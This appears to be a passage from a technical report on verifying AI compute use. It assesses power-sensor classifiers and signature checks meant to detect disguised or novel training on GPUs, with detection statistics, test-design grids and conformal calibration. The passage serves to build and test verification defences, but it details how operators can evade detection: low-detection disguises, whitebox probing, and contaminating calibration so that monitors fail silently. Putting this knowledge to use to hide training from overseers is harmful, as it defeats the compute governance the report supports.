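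The study gives good evidence that recording a method helps. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a family, it caught 100% of that family in every round. Learning from other disguises also helped. A classifier fitted only to undisguised work caught none of one round 2 family, while one also fitted to other disguises caught 80.4%. That classifier must have learned something that several ways of hiding backpropagation have in common, though that could simply be the backward pass.

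### Gargiulo and Kulp's seventeen models

Gargiulo and Kulp used a smaller and more uniform set of workloads and a much faster sensor. Their current probe took 10 million readings a second from a single H200, in five-second recordings. They recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each ten times during inference and ten times under each of three kinds of training. With 25 kinds of non-AI work, this gave 930 recordings. They then recorded four kinds of disguised training on every model, which added 680 recordings.

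For each model, the training and inference recordings use the same batch size wherever memory allowed, so a classifier can't tell training from inference by job size alone. The drawback is that the inference recordings in the reference set contain only batched forward passes over whole prompts, with no decode.

Their detector uses one random forest to separate AI work from other work and another to separate training from inference. Both use 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the signal. Of these, 22 describe how the signal's energy spreads over frequencies. On models left out of the fit, the detector reached 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Sampling 256 times more slowly reduced accuracy only to about 95%, so most of the useful information lies at low frequencies.

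They also compared leaving out a disguise with leaving out a model. The ranges below are 95% intervals for the detection rate, calculated by resampling the 17 models.

| Recordings | Fitted to undisguised work only | Disguise left out | Model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered update schedule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
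| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

On the hardest disguise, the detector caught 86–100% when the model was new and 48–88% when the disguise was new. The intervals overlap slightly, but Gargiulo and Kulp reasonably conclude that an unfamiliar disguise is a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model. Rahman and Tajdari's results fit this, since they lost a few points at most when they left out a workload or a chip, but more than half of the detections in the worst case when they left out a disguise.

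The added rule, the dip detector described earlier, raised detection of the hardest disguise to 98–100%. Gargiulo and Kulp were careful to set its threshold using only undisguised recordings. But they designed the rule after seeing which disguise had evaded the forests, so this result estimates how well they can repair a known weakness. They also chose the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on the undisguised recordings, so those recordings can't show its false-alarm rate on new workloads.

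The comparison doesn't test a new disguise on a new model, which is the combination an inspector is most likely to face. Whenever Gargiulo and Kulp left out a disguise, the fit still included undisguised recordings of every model. The 17 models are also fairly similar, all language models of moderate size, so workloads from a much smaller or larger model, or one that generates images, might be harder to classify.

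### Leaving out permitted work

Both studies mostly looked for training that the classifier would miss. A classifier can also fail by flagging an unfamiliar kind of inference as training. Rahman and Tajdari list inference servers with many simultaneous users among the workloads they did not test, although serving many users at once is probably one of the most common uses of a data-centre GPU.

Kimpson tested the two sets of forests that Gargiulo and Kulp had published on new recordings from the same model of GPU. The forests fitted without disguises wrongly flagged 2.4% of permitted prefill as training, but missed every window of one run in which training shared the chip with inference. The forests fitted with disguises detected that run, but also flagged every window of permitted prefill. This is surprising because prefill-like forward passes were the only inference in the data used to fit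 either version. Some of the disguised recordings are mostly inference but are labeled "training", which may be why the forests fitted to them classified prefill as training.

Part of the disagreement could come from the equipment. Kimpson sampled the current about 50 times more slowly and ran a much smaller model of 168 million parameters. Even so, the two versions looked nearly equal on undisguised training in the original study, and a verifier could not have learned from that study that one would miss hidden training and the other would flag permitted work.

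Classifiers that Kimpson fitted to recordings from the monitored GPU did much better. When Kimpson left out each of five kinds of disguise in turn, the classifiers caught every window of four kinds and at least 76% of the windows in every run of the fifth. But 98.8% of the permitted windows used to set the threshold scored zero, so the threshold was also zero. One vote for "training" among 500 trees was then enough to flag a window that the first stage had classed as AI work. A threshold this low raises the detection rates, but small changes in permitted work could cause many false alarms. Kimpson recommends leaving out permitted workloads as well as disguises, and an evaluator should report the detection and false-alarm rates at the same threshold.

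### None of the families was a new learning algorithm

Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families, Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises and Kimpson's five all rearrange, slow down, mix or divide ordinary backpropagation. None of the three studies recorded any other learning algorithm, so none could leave one out of its reference set. Their results support some optimism about recognising rearranged backpropagation, especially for training across several GPUs, but they include no detection rates for zeroth-order fine-tuning, evolution strategies, forward-only rules or local learning.

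An evaluator could run the missing test with recordings like those described in the previous two sections. They would fit the classifier to permitted work and to backpropagation, both disguised and undisguised, and then score it on one family of learning algorithms at a time. They should leave each tested family out of the reference set completely, including variants that share its code.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to include the matching inference in the reference set. For a zeroth-order run, this could be batch scoring of the same texts. If the reference set includes recordings of that scoring labeled "inference", the classifier will probably give the zeroth-order run the same label. If it doesn't, the classifier might flag both workloads, and the evaluator could mistake this for detection of training. The fairest approach is to run the test both ways.

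### What a count of families can support

Suppose a classifier caught every family left out of the fit. If the families are independent samples from some large population, and a share *p* of that population would escape the classifier, then the chance of catching 20 out of 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If the classifier would miss more than 14% of families, it would catch all 20 in a test less than 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance of missing the next family is at most about 14%. The evaluator needs 59 families without a miss to lower that bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

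If a family counts as missed when the classifier catches less than 90% of it, Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers actually missed five of the 20. The upper bound is then about 46%, the value of *p* at which five or fewer misses in 20 would have a 5% chance. Their results are thus compatible with nearly half of all new families falling below 90%.

The bound depends on how the evaluator defines a miss. At a cut-off of 80%, Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers missed two families, which gives a bound of 28%. At 95%, they missed six, which gives a bound of 51%. The evaluator should therefore choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

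The definition of a family matters even more. Rahman and Tajdari sort their disguises into six general techniques, and several families are variants of one another. The four multi-GPU families, for example, adapt two of the single-GPU ones. Related families tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 families carry less information than 20 independent ones would. Three of the six techniques include a family that fell below 90%, so counting each technique as one sample raises the bound to about 85%. That is probably too harsh, because a technique counts as missed even if only one of its families was. Still, an evaluator could lower the bound just by dividing the same disguises into more families.

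Gargiulo and Kulp left out only four disguises. With the added rule they caught at least 98% of each, but even if we ignore how they designed the rule, four successes out of four give an upper bound of 53% on the chance of missing a fifth. Tests on learning algorithms are limited in the same way. The previous two sections described perhaps five distinct families: two-sided zeroth-order steps, evolution strategies, Forward-Forward, direct feedback alignment and local learning. Even if a classifier caught all five without having seen any of them, the upper bound on the chance of missing a sixth would still be 45%.

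### When somebody chooses the method

These bounds assume that the next family comes from the same population as the earlier ones. That may be roughly true when a company adopts a new training method to save memory or money without considering how it affects sensor readings, so whether the classifier catches it is partly luck. Even then, the population changes as research moves on, so a bound from 2026 may not hold in 2028.

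The assumption fails if the operator wants to avoid detection. An operator who knows the detection rates will pick the method with the lowest one. Against Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers, that rate is 43%, so the 92% average would be almost irrelevant. An operator with a copy of the classifier could also keep trying new methods. If each had a 14% chance of escaping, the highest rate that a perfect record on 20 families would not rule out, at least one of ten independent attempts would escape with 78% probability.

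How much operators would know about the classifier is debatable. Rahman and Tajdari designed their round 5 disguises with full access to the classifier and call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A 2026 forum post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, replies that states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector before signing a treaty, so nobody would have to steal it. This seems right for treaties, but a cloud company that monitors its customers could keep its classifier secret. A customer could still build a similar one with help from materials that both research groups have released.

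The post recommends publishing the algorithm and keeping the measurement schedule secret. A random schedule makes it harder for an operator to pause training during measurements. It doesn't help if the method always looks like inference, because the schedule only randomizes which windows the verifier measures, and the operator still chooses the method deliberately.

Cost partly limits the operator's choice. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that such losses would be uneconomic for the largest models. The forum post points out that an operator who does not care about money "can pay and they can wait". An evaluator can report each family's cost along with its detection rate, so that readers can find the least detectable family that a particular operator could afford.

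Any summary should report the result for the worst family next to the mean, because the mean is easy to improve without making the classifier better. If Rahman and Tajdari added 20 more families that their classifiers always caught, the mean would rise from 92.2% to 96.1%, but the operator's best option would still be the family the classifiers caught 43% of the time. The median is even less informative, since it is already above 99%.

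The lowest of 20 measured rates is also partly due to chance, particularly when it comes from only a few variants, as it does here. The evaluator should make fresh recordings of the worst family and report the new rate too, along with how the missed windows are spread over the runs. If the classifier flags 43% of the windows in every run, a run lasting several days will raise many alarms, so an inspector can probably catch it. Watching for longer will not help if the classifier flags every window in some runs and none in others.

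## Building test workloads for methods not yet invented

An evaluator has only about five families of alternative learning algorithms to hold out, and an operator may use a method that belongs to none of them. To test for this, the evaluator can combine parts of published methods in ways that no paper describes. How much this helps depends on whether new methods are mostly recombinations of existing ones.

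### What researchers change when they invent a method

For zeroth-order training, there is some evidence that they are. Li and Ding split a zeroth-order step into four parts. The direction is the parameter change to test, the query is the set of losses to measure, the estimator turns those losses into a slope, and the update uses the slope to compute new parameters. In MeZO, the direction is random noise across all the weights, and the query is one loss on each side of the current parameters. The estimator divides the difference between the two losses by the distance between the two points, and the update is a plain gradient descent step using the estimated slope.

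Li and Ding compared 30 later methods with MeZO on four parts: the direction, the query, the estimator and the update. Eleven methods changed one part, 14 changed two, and five changed three. The direction changed most often, in 20 methods, and the update least often, in eight. For example, LOZO mainly changes the direction, while ZoAR reuses losses from earlier steps, which changes the query and the estimator.

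This evidence is weaker than it looks because Li and Ding included only methods they could describe using the four parts, and left out hybrids that also use backpropagation. Their audit could not have found a method with a fifth part, so it doesn't show how often researchers invent one. It also leaves out differences in software, which can affect a sensor's readings just as much. For instance, Infer-ZO runs LOZO's algorithm two to ten times faster than LOZO's own code.

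### Splitting training in general

The same approach can be extended to all training by asking four questions about a run. The options below come from published methods.

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| How the run scores a change | Loss on existing data; reward for a finished answer; a separate loss for each layer |
| How it assigns credit to parameters | Full backward pass; backward pass inside each block; random perturbations; each layer's own activity |
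| Where it stores the update | In the model's weights; in separate matrices beside them |
| What workers exchange | Weight changes at every step; scores only; whole weights after many separate steps |

Scoring roughly corresponds to Li and Ding's query. Credit assignment combines their direction and estimator, which together decide which parameters move and by how much. Backpropagation determines both at once. The last part has no counterpart in Li and Ding's work, which describes a single optimizer, while a verifier may be monitoring thousands of chips. It matters a great deal for some detectors, such as the one Kimpson and colleagues built for whole data centres, which tracks the rhythm of synchronised steps. In simulation, that detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

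Credit assignment has the most variety, with options well beyond feedback alignment and Forward-Forward. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) reviews rules that rely on local interactions instead of a global error signal. *Local Synaptic Rules Can Implement a SIGReg Gradient Without Backpropagation* (2026) derives rules that need no labels and update the weights once per input. Most training updates the weights once per batch, so a run using these rules might write to memory in a pattern that no classifier has been trained on.

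### A small worked grid

The grid below pairs methods of credit assignment with what workers exchange, and covers only runs that store the update in the model's weights. "Recorded" means a classifier study has included the combination, and "published" means someone has trained a model that way. "Untried" means only that none of the papers described so far reports trying it.

| Credit assignment | Weight changes at every step | Scores only | Whole weights after many separate steps |
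|---|---|---|---|
| Full backward pass | Recorded | Makes no sense | Published (INTELLECT-1) |
| Backward pass inside each block | Published (SOLO) | Makes no sense | Untried |
| Random perturbations | Possible but wasteful | Published (EGGROLL) | Untried |
| Each layer's own activity | Untried | Makes no sense | Untried |

Three cells make no sense because a worker can't reconstruct another worker's weight change from a score alone. With random perturbations, it can reconstruct the change from the score and the random seed, which reproduces the noise. Workers using perturbations could instead send each other full gradient estimates, but these would contain no more information than the seeds and scores. This wasteful version still belongs in the test set because an engineer might build it by adapting software that already averages gradients.

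An evaluator could build a workload for each of the four untried cells. In the third row, for example, each chip would run zeroth-order steps independently for a while, and then all the chips would average their weights. Storing the update in separate matrices gives a second version of every sensible cell.

The four parts give 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations, before removing those that make no sense. Ordinary backpropagation is one of them, and 31 others differ from it in one or two parts. Testing only those 31, as Li and Ding's count might suggest, would miss existing evolution strategies that learn from rewards and exchange only scores, because they differ from backpropagation in three parts. It is safer to start with combinations that are one or two changes away from at least one published method.

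An evaluator should be slow to declare a cell impossible. For example, reinforcement learning can train a model with backward passes even when the reward is only right or wrong and so has no slope. It uses the reward to weight the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own choices.

### Why unpromising methods should stay in the grid

It is also risky to remove methods because they look too inefficient for anyone to use, as Iraq's uranium programme shows. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered a factory for electromagnetic isotope separation. This technique sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238. According to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), the factory put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

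The United States had used this technique in the Manhattan Project, and the Iraqis started from unclassified data about that work. Even so, Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, write that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked it. It had always seemed unpromising, and the experts had not considered how far modern equipment could improve it. The Iraqis used computer controls to keep their machines running more than half the time. The main plant, at Tarmiya, had room for 70 separators and, at its design output, could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Only eight separators were running when the war began.

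Before the inspection, Tarmiya had been recorded as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Inspectors at the site ruled out both, partly because it had far more electrical equipment than either would need, including 132 one-megawatt transformers beside a single building. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) published photographs of the huge magnet poles that inspectors later found. A classifier can make a similar mistake because it has to give every workload one of the labels it already knows.

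Some people had noticed earlier. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes how an Iraqi engineer asked about a large magnet at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 1979. Gsponer, a physicist there, worked out what it could be for and named Iraq in a 1980 document about the technique. The report is self-published and polemical. It suggests that Western governments knew more than they admitted, which would make the failure partly political.

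The case supports keeping known options in the test set even when experts think nobody would choose them. It doesn't show that a grid would have covered a truly new method, because any full list of enrichment techniques would have included this one. An IAEA reference work could serve as a model for organising a list of known options. *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* (Feldman and Reed, 2017) describes it as a set of volumes, one for each major step in producing nuclear fuel, that helps analysts connect indicators with nuclear activities. An evaluator could write a similar entry for each option in the grid, listing the traces it should leave in power and memory.

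### Learning rules that a program generates

A person filling in a grid will tend to choose combinations that seem natural, while programs that search for learning rules tend to produce different ones. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) automates the search for networks that mix several rules, so a single run need not fit in one cell of the grid. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, go further and generate the rules automatically.

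Their program gives each layer its own loss, built from simple terms. For a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*, these could include ‖*x*‖², *y*ᵀ*Wx* and ‖*y*ᵀ*W*‖². The program lists every such term that it can make from the layer's own quantities and those of nearby layers, up to a set number of factors. The loss for a layer is then

*L* = *α*₁*T*₁ + *α*₂*T*₂ + …

where each *T* is one of the terms and each *α* is a coefficient that starts at zero. The program trains a fresh set of small networks with this rule, measures how well they do on the actual task, adjusts the coefficients and starts again. In the classification experiment, it did this 4,200 times.

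The number of possible terms grows quickly. A three-layer network has 88 with up to four factors per term and access to only the next layer, and 1,019 with up to six factors and access to all later layers.

The rules learn something, though not as much as backpropagation. Perin and colleagues compared them with networks in which the early layers stayed frozen and only the later ones learned. Relative to the frozen network, the generated rules achieved about 40% of the loss reduction that backpropagation did on classifying images, 70% on reconstructing them and 32% on a task without labels. In the classification task, the rule reached 67% accuracy, compared with 63% for the frozen network and 71% for backpropagation. A network whose first layer was fixed to the main patterns in the data, found by a standard statistical method, did slightly better than the rule, with 68%.

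These networks are tiny. The classifier has 784 weights and reads one row of pixels from each image, so it would barely use a data-centre chip. An evaluator would have to apply the rule to a much larger network, which may not work. When Perin and colleagues doubled the width of the first layer, the rule still partly worked, but it performed worse and training seemed less stable.

A thousand generated rules may also produce far fewer distinct power traces. Changing a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6 changes what the network learns but not the operations the chip performs. Even rules with different terms can need similar computation. The update from the term ‖*Wx*‖² is proportional to (*Wx*)*x*ᵀ, which is almost the same product that Forward-Forward uses. The evaluator should therefore group the rules by the operations they require and record one or two from each group. A generated rule is most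 useful when it needs an operation, or an order of operations, that nobody had thought to include.

### Paired runs with and without learning

If a classifier flags one of these unfamiliar workloads, the evaluator still has to find out why. Li and Ding's matched inference workload, which leaves out the perturbations and the update, is a convenient control.

A second control does everything the training run does, including computing the update, but then discards the result. It should write the old values back to memory, so the chip moves about as much data as it would if it kept the new ones. Comparing the training run with both controls separates several explanations for the classifier's result.

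| Training run | Same run, updates discarded | Matched inference | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | The classifier detects the extra work that this method does, whether or not the model learns |
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | The classifier responds to something that all three share, and will probably flag permitted bulk jobs too |
| Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | The recordings differ in some incidental way, and the evaluator should repeat them |
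| Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | The classifier misses this method |

The first row is probably the best result a power sensor can give. Kimpson recorded training runs that discarded every update, and a detector fitted only to permitted work flagged every window of them, just as it flagged real training. A flagged discarded run should therefore not count as a false alarm in the same way as a flagged chat service, and the results should list the two in separate columns.

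Besides matching the chip and the data, the evaluator should alternate between the three runs. Otherwise, a change in temperature or background software during the day could look like an effect of learning.

### Known training that lies close to permitted work

A test set also needs training runs that the detector is supposed to catch. If the detector misses them, the evaluator can't interpret its failure to flag other workloads. Ordinary fine-tuning, the obvious choice, may be too easy to detect. In one of Kimpson's experiments, some training had contaminated the recordings used to set the detector's threshold. The detector still flagged more than 99.66% of the windows from ordinary training, but it caught none of the training that shared a chip with inference. A verifier who tested it only on ordinary training would have concluded that it was working.

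Kimpson recommends controls that resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training they represent. An evaluator could use several, ranging from ordinary fine-tuning to zeroth-order steps on the same texts that a permitted job scores. If the detector misses the easiest control, something is broken, and the other results mean little. If it catches the easy ones but misses the harder ones, the evaluator should report roughly where detection starts to fail. If it catches them all, it works on these kinds of training, but an unfamiliar method could still resemble permitted work more closely than any of the controls.

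### Workloads from a team that has not seen the detector

In all three classifier studies, the people who built the detector also built the workloads that tested it. Rahman and Tajdari used 93 distinct training workloads, including 59 disguises of their own, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded their four disguises themselves. This is a sensible way to develop a detector, but researchers who know which features it uses may unintentionally build workloads that suit it.

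For a blind test, the developers would first freeze the detector. A second team would receive the definition of training, a description of the chips and perhaps the grid, but no information about the detector. This team would build training workloads and matched permitted ones, since a detector that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The developers would then score the unlabeled recordings, and a third party would compare the scores with the labels.

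A good result would be evidence that the detector handles methods that competent people choose for their own reasons. It would be much weaker evidence that the detector can handle an operator who has studied it, a case Rahman and Tajdari tested in their last round. If the detector did much worse than on its developers' own workloads, the developers' published figures probably depended on which workloads they chose. Even a blind team will have read many of the same papers as the developers, so it should include people from other fields, such as neuroscience or numerical optimisation.

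A blind test set also stops being blind once the developers study its missed recordings and use them to repair the detector. Those recordings are then development data, and the next test needs new ones.

### What the grid leaves out

A grid contains only combinations of parts that its author already knows, and even a published method may not fit it neatly. For example, SOLO's modules share an output matrix that is neither a score nor a weight change, and the modules may all be on one chip. An evaluator could add a row for that matrix, but only after reading about SOLO.

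The cells also don't count as separate families in a bound on future misses, because a classifier that misses random perturbations will probably miss them in every column.

Many combinations will also fail to learn anything useful. These runs are poor tests because an operator has no reason to use them. Before counting a workload towards the detection rate, the evaluator should check that it beats a version of itself with shuffled scores or frozen layers on held-out data. A combination that fails might still work with a better step size or a larger population, so the evaluator should set a tuning budget in advance and list the combinations that failed within it. Anyone who later finds better settings can then add those combinations to the test.

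## Checking for declared work instead of recognising training

Held-out families, generated combinations and blind teams can show where a classifier fails, but the classifier still has to learn from examples of training, and an operator may use a method that nobody has recorded. A signature check learns only from declared work, so it needs neither examples nor a definition of training. The operator declares the workloads that a chip will run, the verifier records the chip running them, and a detector flags anything unlike the recordings.

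### Where the idea comes from

The proposal goes back to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They considered what would happen if one country built a classifier on its own chips and used it on another country's data centre. The second country might use different models, software or even chips of its own design, so the classifier would face workloads unlike those it learned from. The second country could also run any code it liked, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might accept training at half speed if that fooled the classifier.

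In the proposed alternative, an inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while the inspector confirms what is running and records measurements such as power draw and network traffic. The inspector then leaves, and the verifier compares later measurements with the recordings. If the later measurements stop matching, the inspector can ask to see the code again. An operator who wanted to hide training would have to make it look like one particular workload on that particular hardware, which is harder than just making it look unlike training.

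The arrangement also protects some secrets. A model should draw about the same power answering questions about sport as about cybersecurity, so the inspector could record it on harmless data without seeing the sensitive requests. The inspector still sees the code, though, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time and have limited contact with home. Baker and colleagues propose a variant in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware. This needs less access, but the recordings then have to be valid for the operator's chips too.

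Scher and Thiergart rated the signature check as highly feasible within two years. They had no experiment to support this, and the earlier studies they relied on had identified workloads from power draw when nobody was trying to hide them.

### Why the list of permitted work has to be closed

Flagging whatever looks unusual is an old idea in computer security, and it has a poor record. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why machine learning was so little used to detect intrusions on computer networks. Kimpson cites them to support the point that abnormal behaviour is hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. On an office network, somebody installs a new program every week, and its traffic looks as unfamiliar as an attack, so the detector cannot distinguish the two.

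An agreement can remove this difficulty by requiring the operator to declare every workload. Any undeclared workload then breaks the rule, so the detector doesn't have to determine whether it is dangerous. This might suit a treaty that covers data centres serving a few popular models, where Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to be used. It suits a cloud company much less, because its customers may run anything lawful and often don't know what they will run next month. A research cluster, where engineers try new code every day, would have the same problem.

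### Kimpson's test on one chip

Kimpson ran what seems to be the first test of a signature check on measurements from outside the chip. A probe on the power cable of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, and all the AI workloads used the same language model, which has 168 million parameters. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, five kinds of disguised training and some non-AI work, none of which were used to build the detector.

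The detector cuts the recording into five-second windows and computes 25 features from each. It scores each window with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. A window unlike the rest tends to be isolated after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to recordings of declared work and set the threshold so that 95% of the windows in separate recordings from another day scored below it.

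The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of each kind of disguised training, and every window in which training and inference ran side by side on the chip. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows on a test day that Kimpson held out.

A verifier would watch continuously and would not send an inspector after one odd window, so Kimpson also ran the check as a monitor. It scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably because of an earlier episode. Kimpson counted these as caught only where the alarm was mostly off between episodes,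 which seems fair.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came while it was idle. The monitor watched declared inference for only 28 minutes. It raised no alarms in that time, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. If 10,000 idle chips each raised a false alarm every 8.35 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,200 an hour.

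The margin was also thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while ordinary training, training run alongside inference, and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629, and resampling the two recordings that set it gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641. The hidden run closest to declared work never scored below 0.658, so it stayed above the threshold throughout, but a somewhat different pair of recordings, or a second model in the declaration, might have changed that.

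Kimpson also tested only one chip and one small model, while a real operator would serve many models at varying load. Kimpson did not tune the disguises to evade the detector, or test LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that had reduced detection most in earlier studies. The 99.9% figure comes from data used during development, and only the false-alarm rates and monitoring results come from the separate test day.

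### What conformal calibration guarantees

Kimpson's way of choosing a threshold is close to conformal calibration, a standard statistical method that comes with a proof. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a wrapper for any detector trained only on normal examples.

The verifier sets aside *n* windows of declared work that played no part in fitting the detector, and scores them. For a new window *x* with score *s*(*x*), where higher means more unusual, the verifier calculates

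*p* = (1 + number of set-aside windows scoring at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

and flags the window if *p* is at most *α*, the false-alarm rate the verifier is willing to accept. Suppose there are 99 set-aside windows and two of them score at least as high as the new one. Then *p* is 3/100, and the verifier flags the window if *α* is 5%.

If the new window is declared work from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it lands in the top five is 5%. This holds however the detector computes its scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states the same result as a limit of *α* on the chance of calling a normal example an outlier. Kimpson's threshold is nearly the same as a conformal one, though Kimpson does not call it that. With Kimpson's 340 windows,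 a conformal threshold would be the 324th lowest score, and Kimpson's falls just above the 323rd.

The guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration recordings. Bates and colleagues point out that a verifier with one unlucky set can have a false-alarm rate above the target indefinitely. With 340 independent windows and a target of 5%, the true rate would usually be between 3% and 7%. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter guarantee that holds for, say, 95% of verifiers.

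The new windows must also come from the same source as the old ones. Kimpson's idle recordings stopped meeting this condition within a day. The check flagged 9% of the idle windows used to set the threshold but only 0.1% of those from the test day. This drift reduced false alarms, but it could as easily have increased them.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over all the work in the calibration set. If 4% of a data centre's permitted work is some rare job, the check could flag that job every time and still meet a 5% target. An operator would experience this as a ban on the job. An evaluator should therefore report the false-alarm rate for each declared workload separately.

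A target of 5% per window is also far too high for continuous use. A chip produces 17,280 five-second windows a day, so the verifier would flag 864 of them even if nothing were wrong. Lower targets need longer recordings, because *p* can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). A rate of one in 100,000 would take 99,999 windows, or about 139 hours of declared work. Requiring three flags out of five, as Kimpson does, reduces false alarms with less recording, but the proof doesn't cover this rule because neighbouring windows share most of their data.

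Statisticians have also studied how to control the share of flags that are false, which might matter more to an inspectorate with limited staff. Bates and colleagues proved that a widely used procedure keeps the expected share below a chosen level when applied to these *p*-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the share that hold at every threshold at once, so a verifier could pick the threshold after seeing the data.

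The calibration guarantee does not give a detection rate for hidden training. That rate is the probability that hidden training scores above the threshold, and nothing in the calibration depends on those scores. The proof would still apply to a detector that ignored the chip and gave each window a random number, and the check would then flag 5% of hidden training as well as 5% of declared work.

### Loud and silent failure

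Kimpson tested the monitor with incomplete recordings and found two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so it appears to be working.

The difference depends on the two uses of the recordings. One part trains the forest to recognise declared work, and the other sets the threshold.

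| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes caught | Behaviour on permitted work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode, idle | Decode, idle | Not measured | Flags every prefill window | Loud |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
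| Decode | Decode, idle | None | No alarms on decode or idle | Silent |

The second and third rows show what happens when a harmless workload is missing from the recordings. Prefill loads the chip so differently from decode that a forest trained without prefill classifies it as foreign, and the alarm stays on for as long as the work runs. This is a nuisance, but the verifier learns that the recordings are incomplete and can add the workload.

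In the last row, the forest was not trained on idle windows, so it gives them high scores. The threshold is set to leave 95% of a set of recordings unflagged, and half of those recordings are idle windows. The threshold therefore rises from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training. This rise did not require anyone to cheat or record anything improper. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it would have missed undeclared prefill as well. Its false-alarm rate stays well within the 5% target, so a verifier who checked only that rate would not notice the problem.

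If an operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can also fail to detect training without any visible sign of the failure. Similarly, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that a few unnoticed outliers in calibration data usually reduce detection without increasing false alarms.

A tester can catch the silent case in the table by running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training in the development recordings, and the silent one flagged 0.17% of it. So the signature check doesn't need examples of training to learn from, but it does need them for testing, including some that closely resemble permitted work, as the previous section explained. Recording the same workloads for learning and testing also makes sense, and would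 have prevented this failure.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check shows only that the chip ran something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time the chip ran non-AI work, while a classifier fitted to the same chip raised no alarms on that work. A higher score also doesn't mean that training is more likely, because training and non-AI work score about the same.

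Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not imply that the state broke the agreement. The operator may have made a mistake or changed something for a good reason. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors should then get. This matters more here than with a classifier, because an operator could reasonably refuse to open its code every time a technician runs a diagnostic program.

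If a verifier dismisses alarms that a classifier labels as something other than training, the signature check loses its advantage for unfamiliar learning algorithms, because the classifier's labels are least reliable for them. Sorting alarms this way could still save a lot of work when the workload is familiar.

### What the change buys against new algorithms

A classifier such as the one Gargiulo and Kulp built catches a new training method if the method happens to share features with recorded training. A signature check catches any method that differs measurably from declared work, which is an easier condition for most methods to meet. Kimpson's non-AI workloads are some evidence for this, although they were not a test of new algorithms. They have little in common with backpropagation, and the check flagged them with no earlier examples of anything like them.

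Local learning methods such as SOLO should be among the easier cases, since they compute both backward products and write new weights at every step. Forward-Forward also does extra arithmetic and updates weights frequently, so a check would probably flag it on a busy chip. Both predictions are based on the algorithms and should be tested against recordings of each method running.

Training methods built almost entirely from forward passes are the hard case, and nobody seems to have tested a signature check against one. The recordings from Kimpson, from Rahman and Tajdari, and from Gargiulo and Kulp include no such methods.

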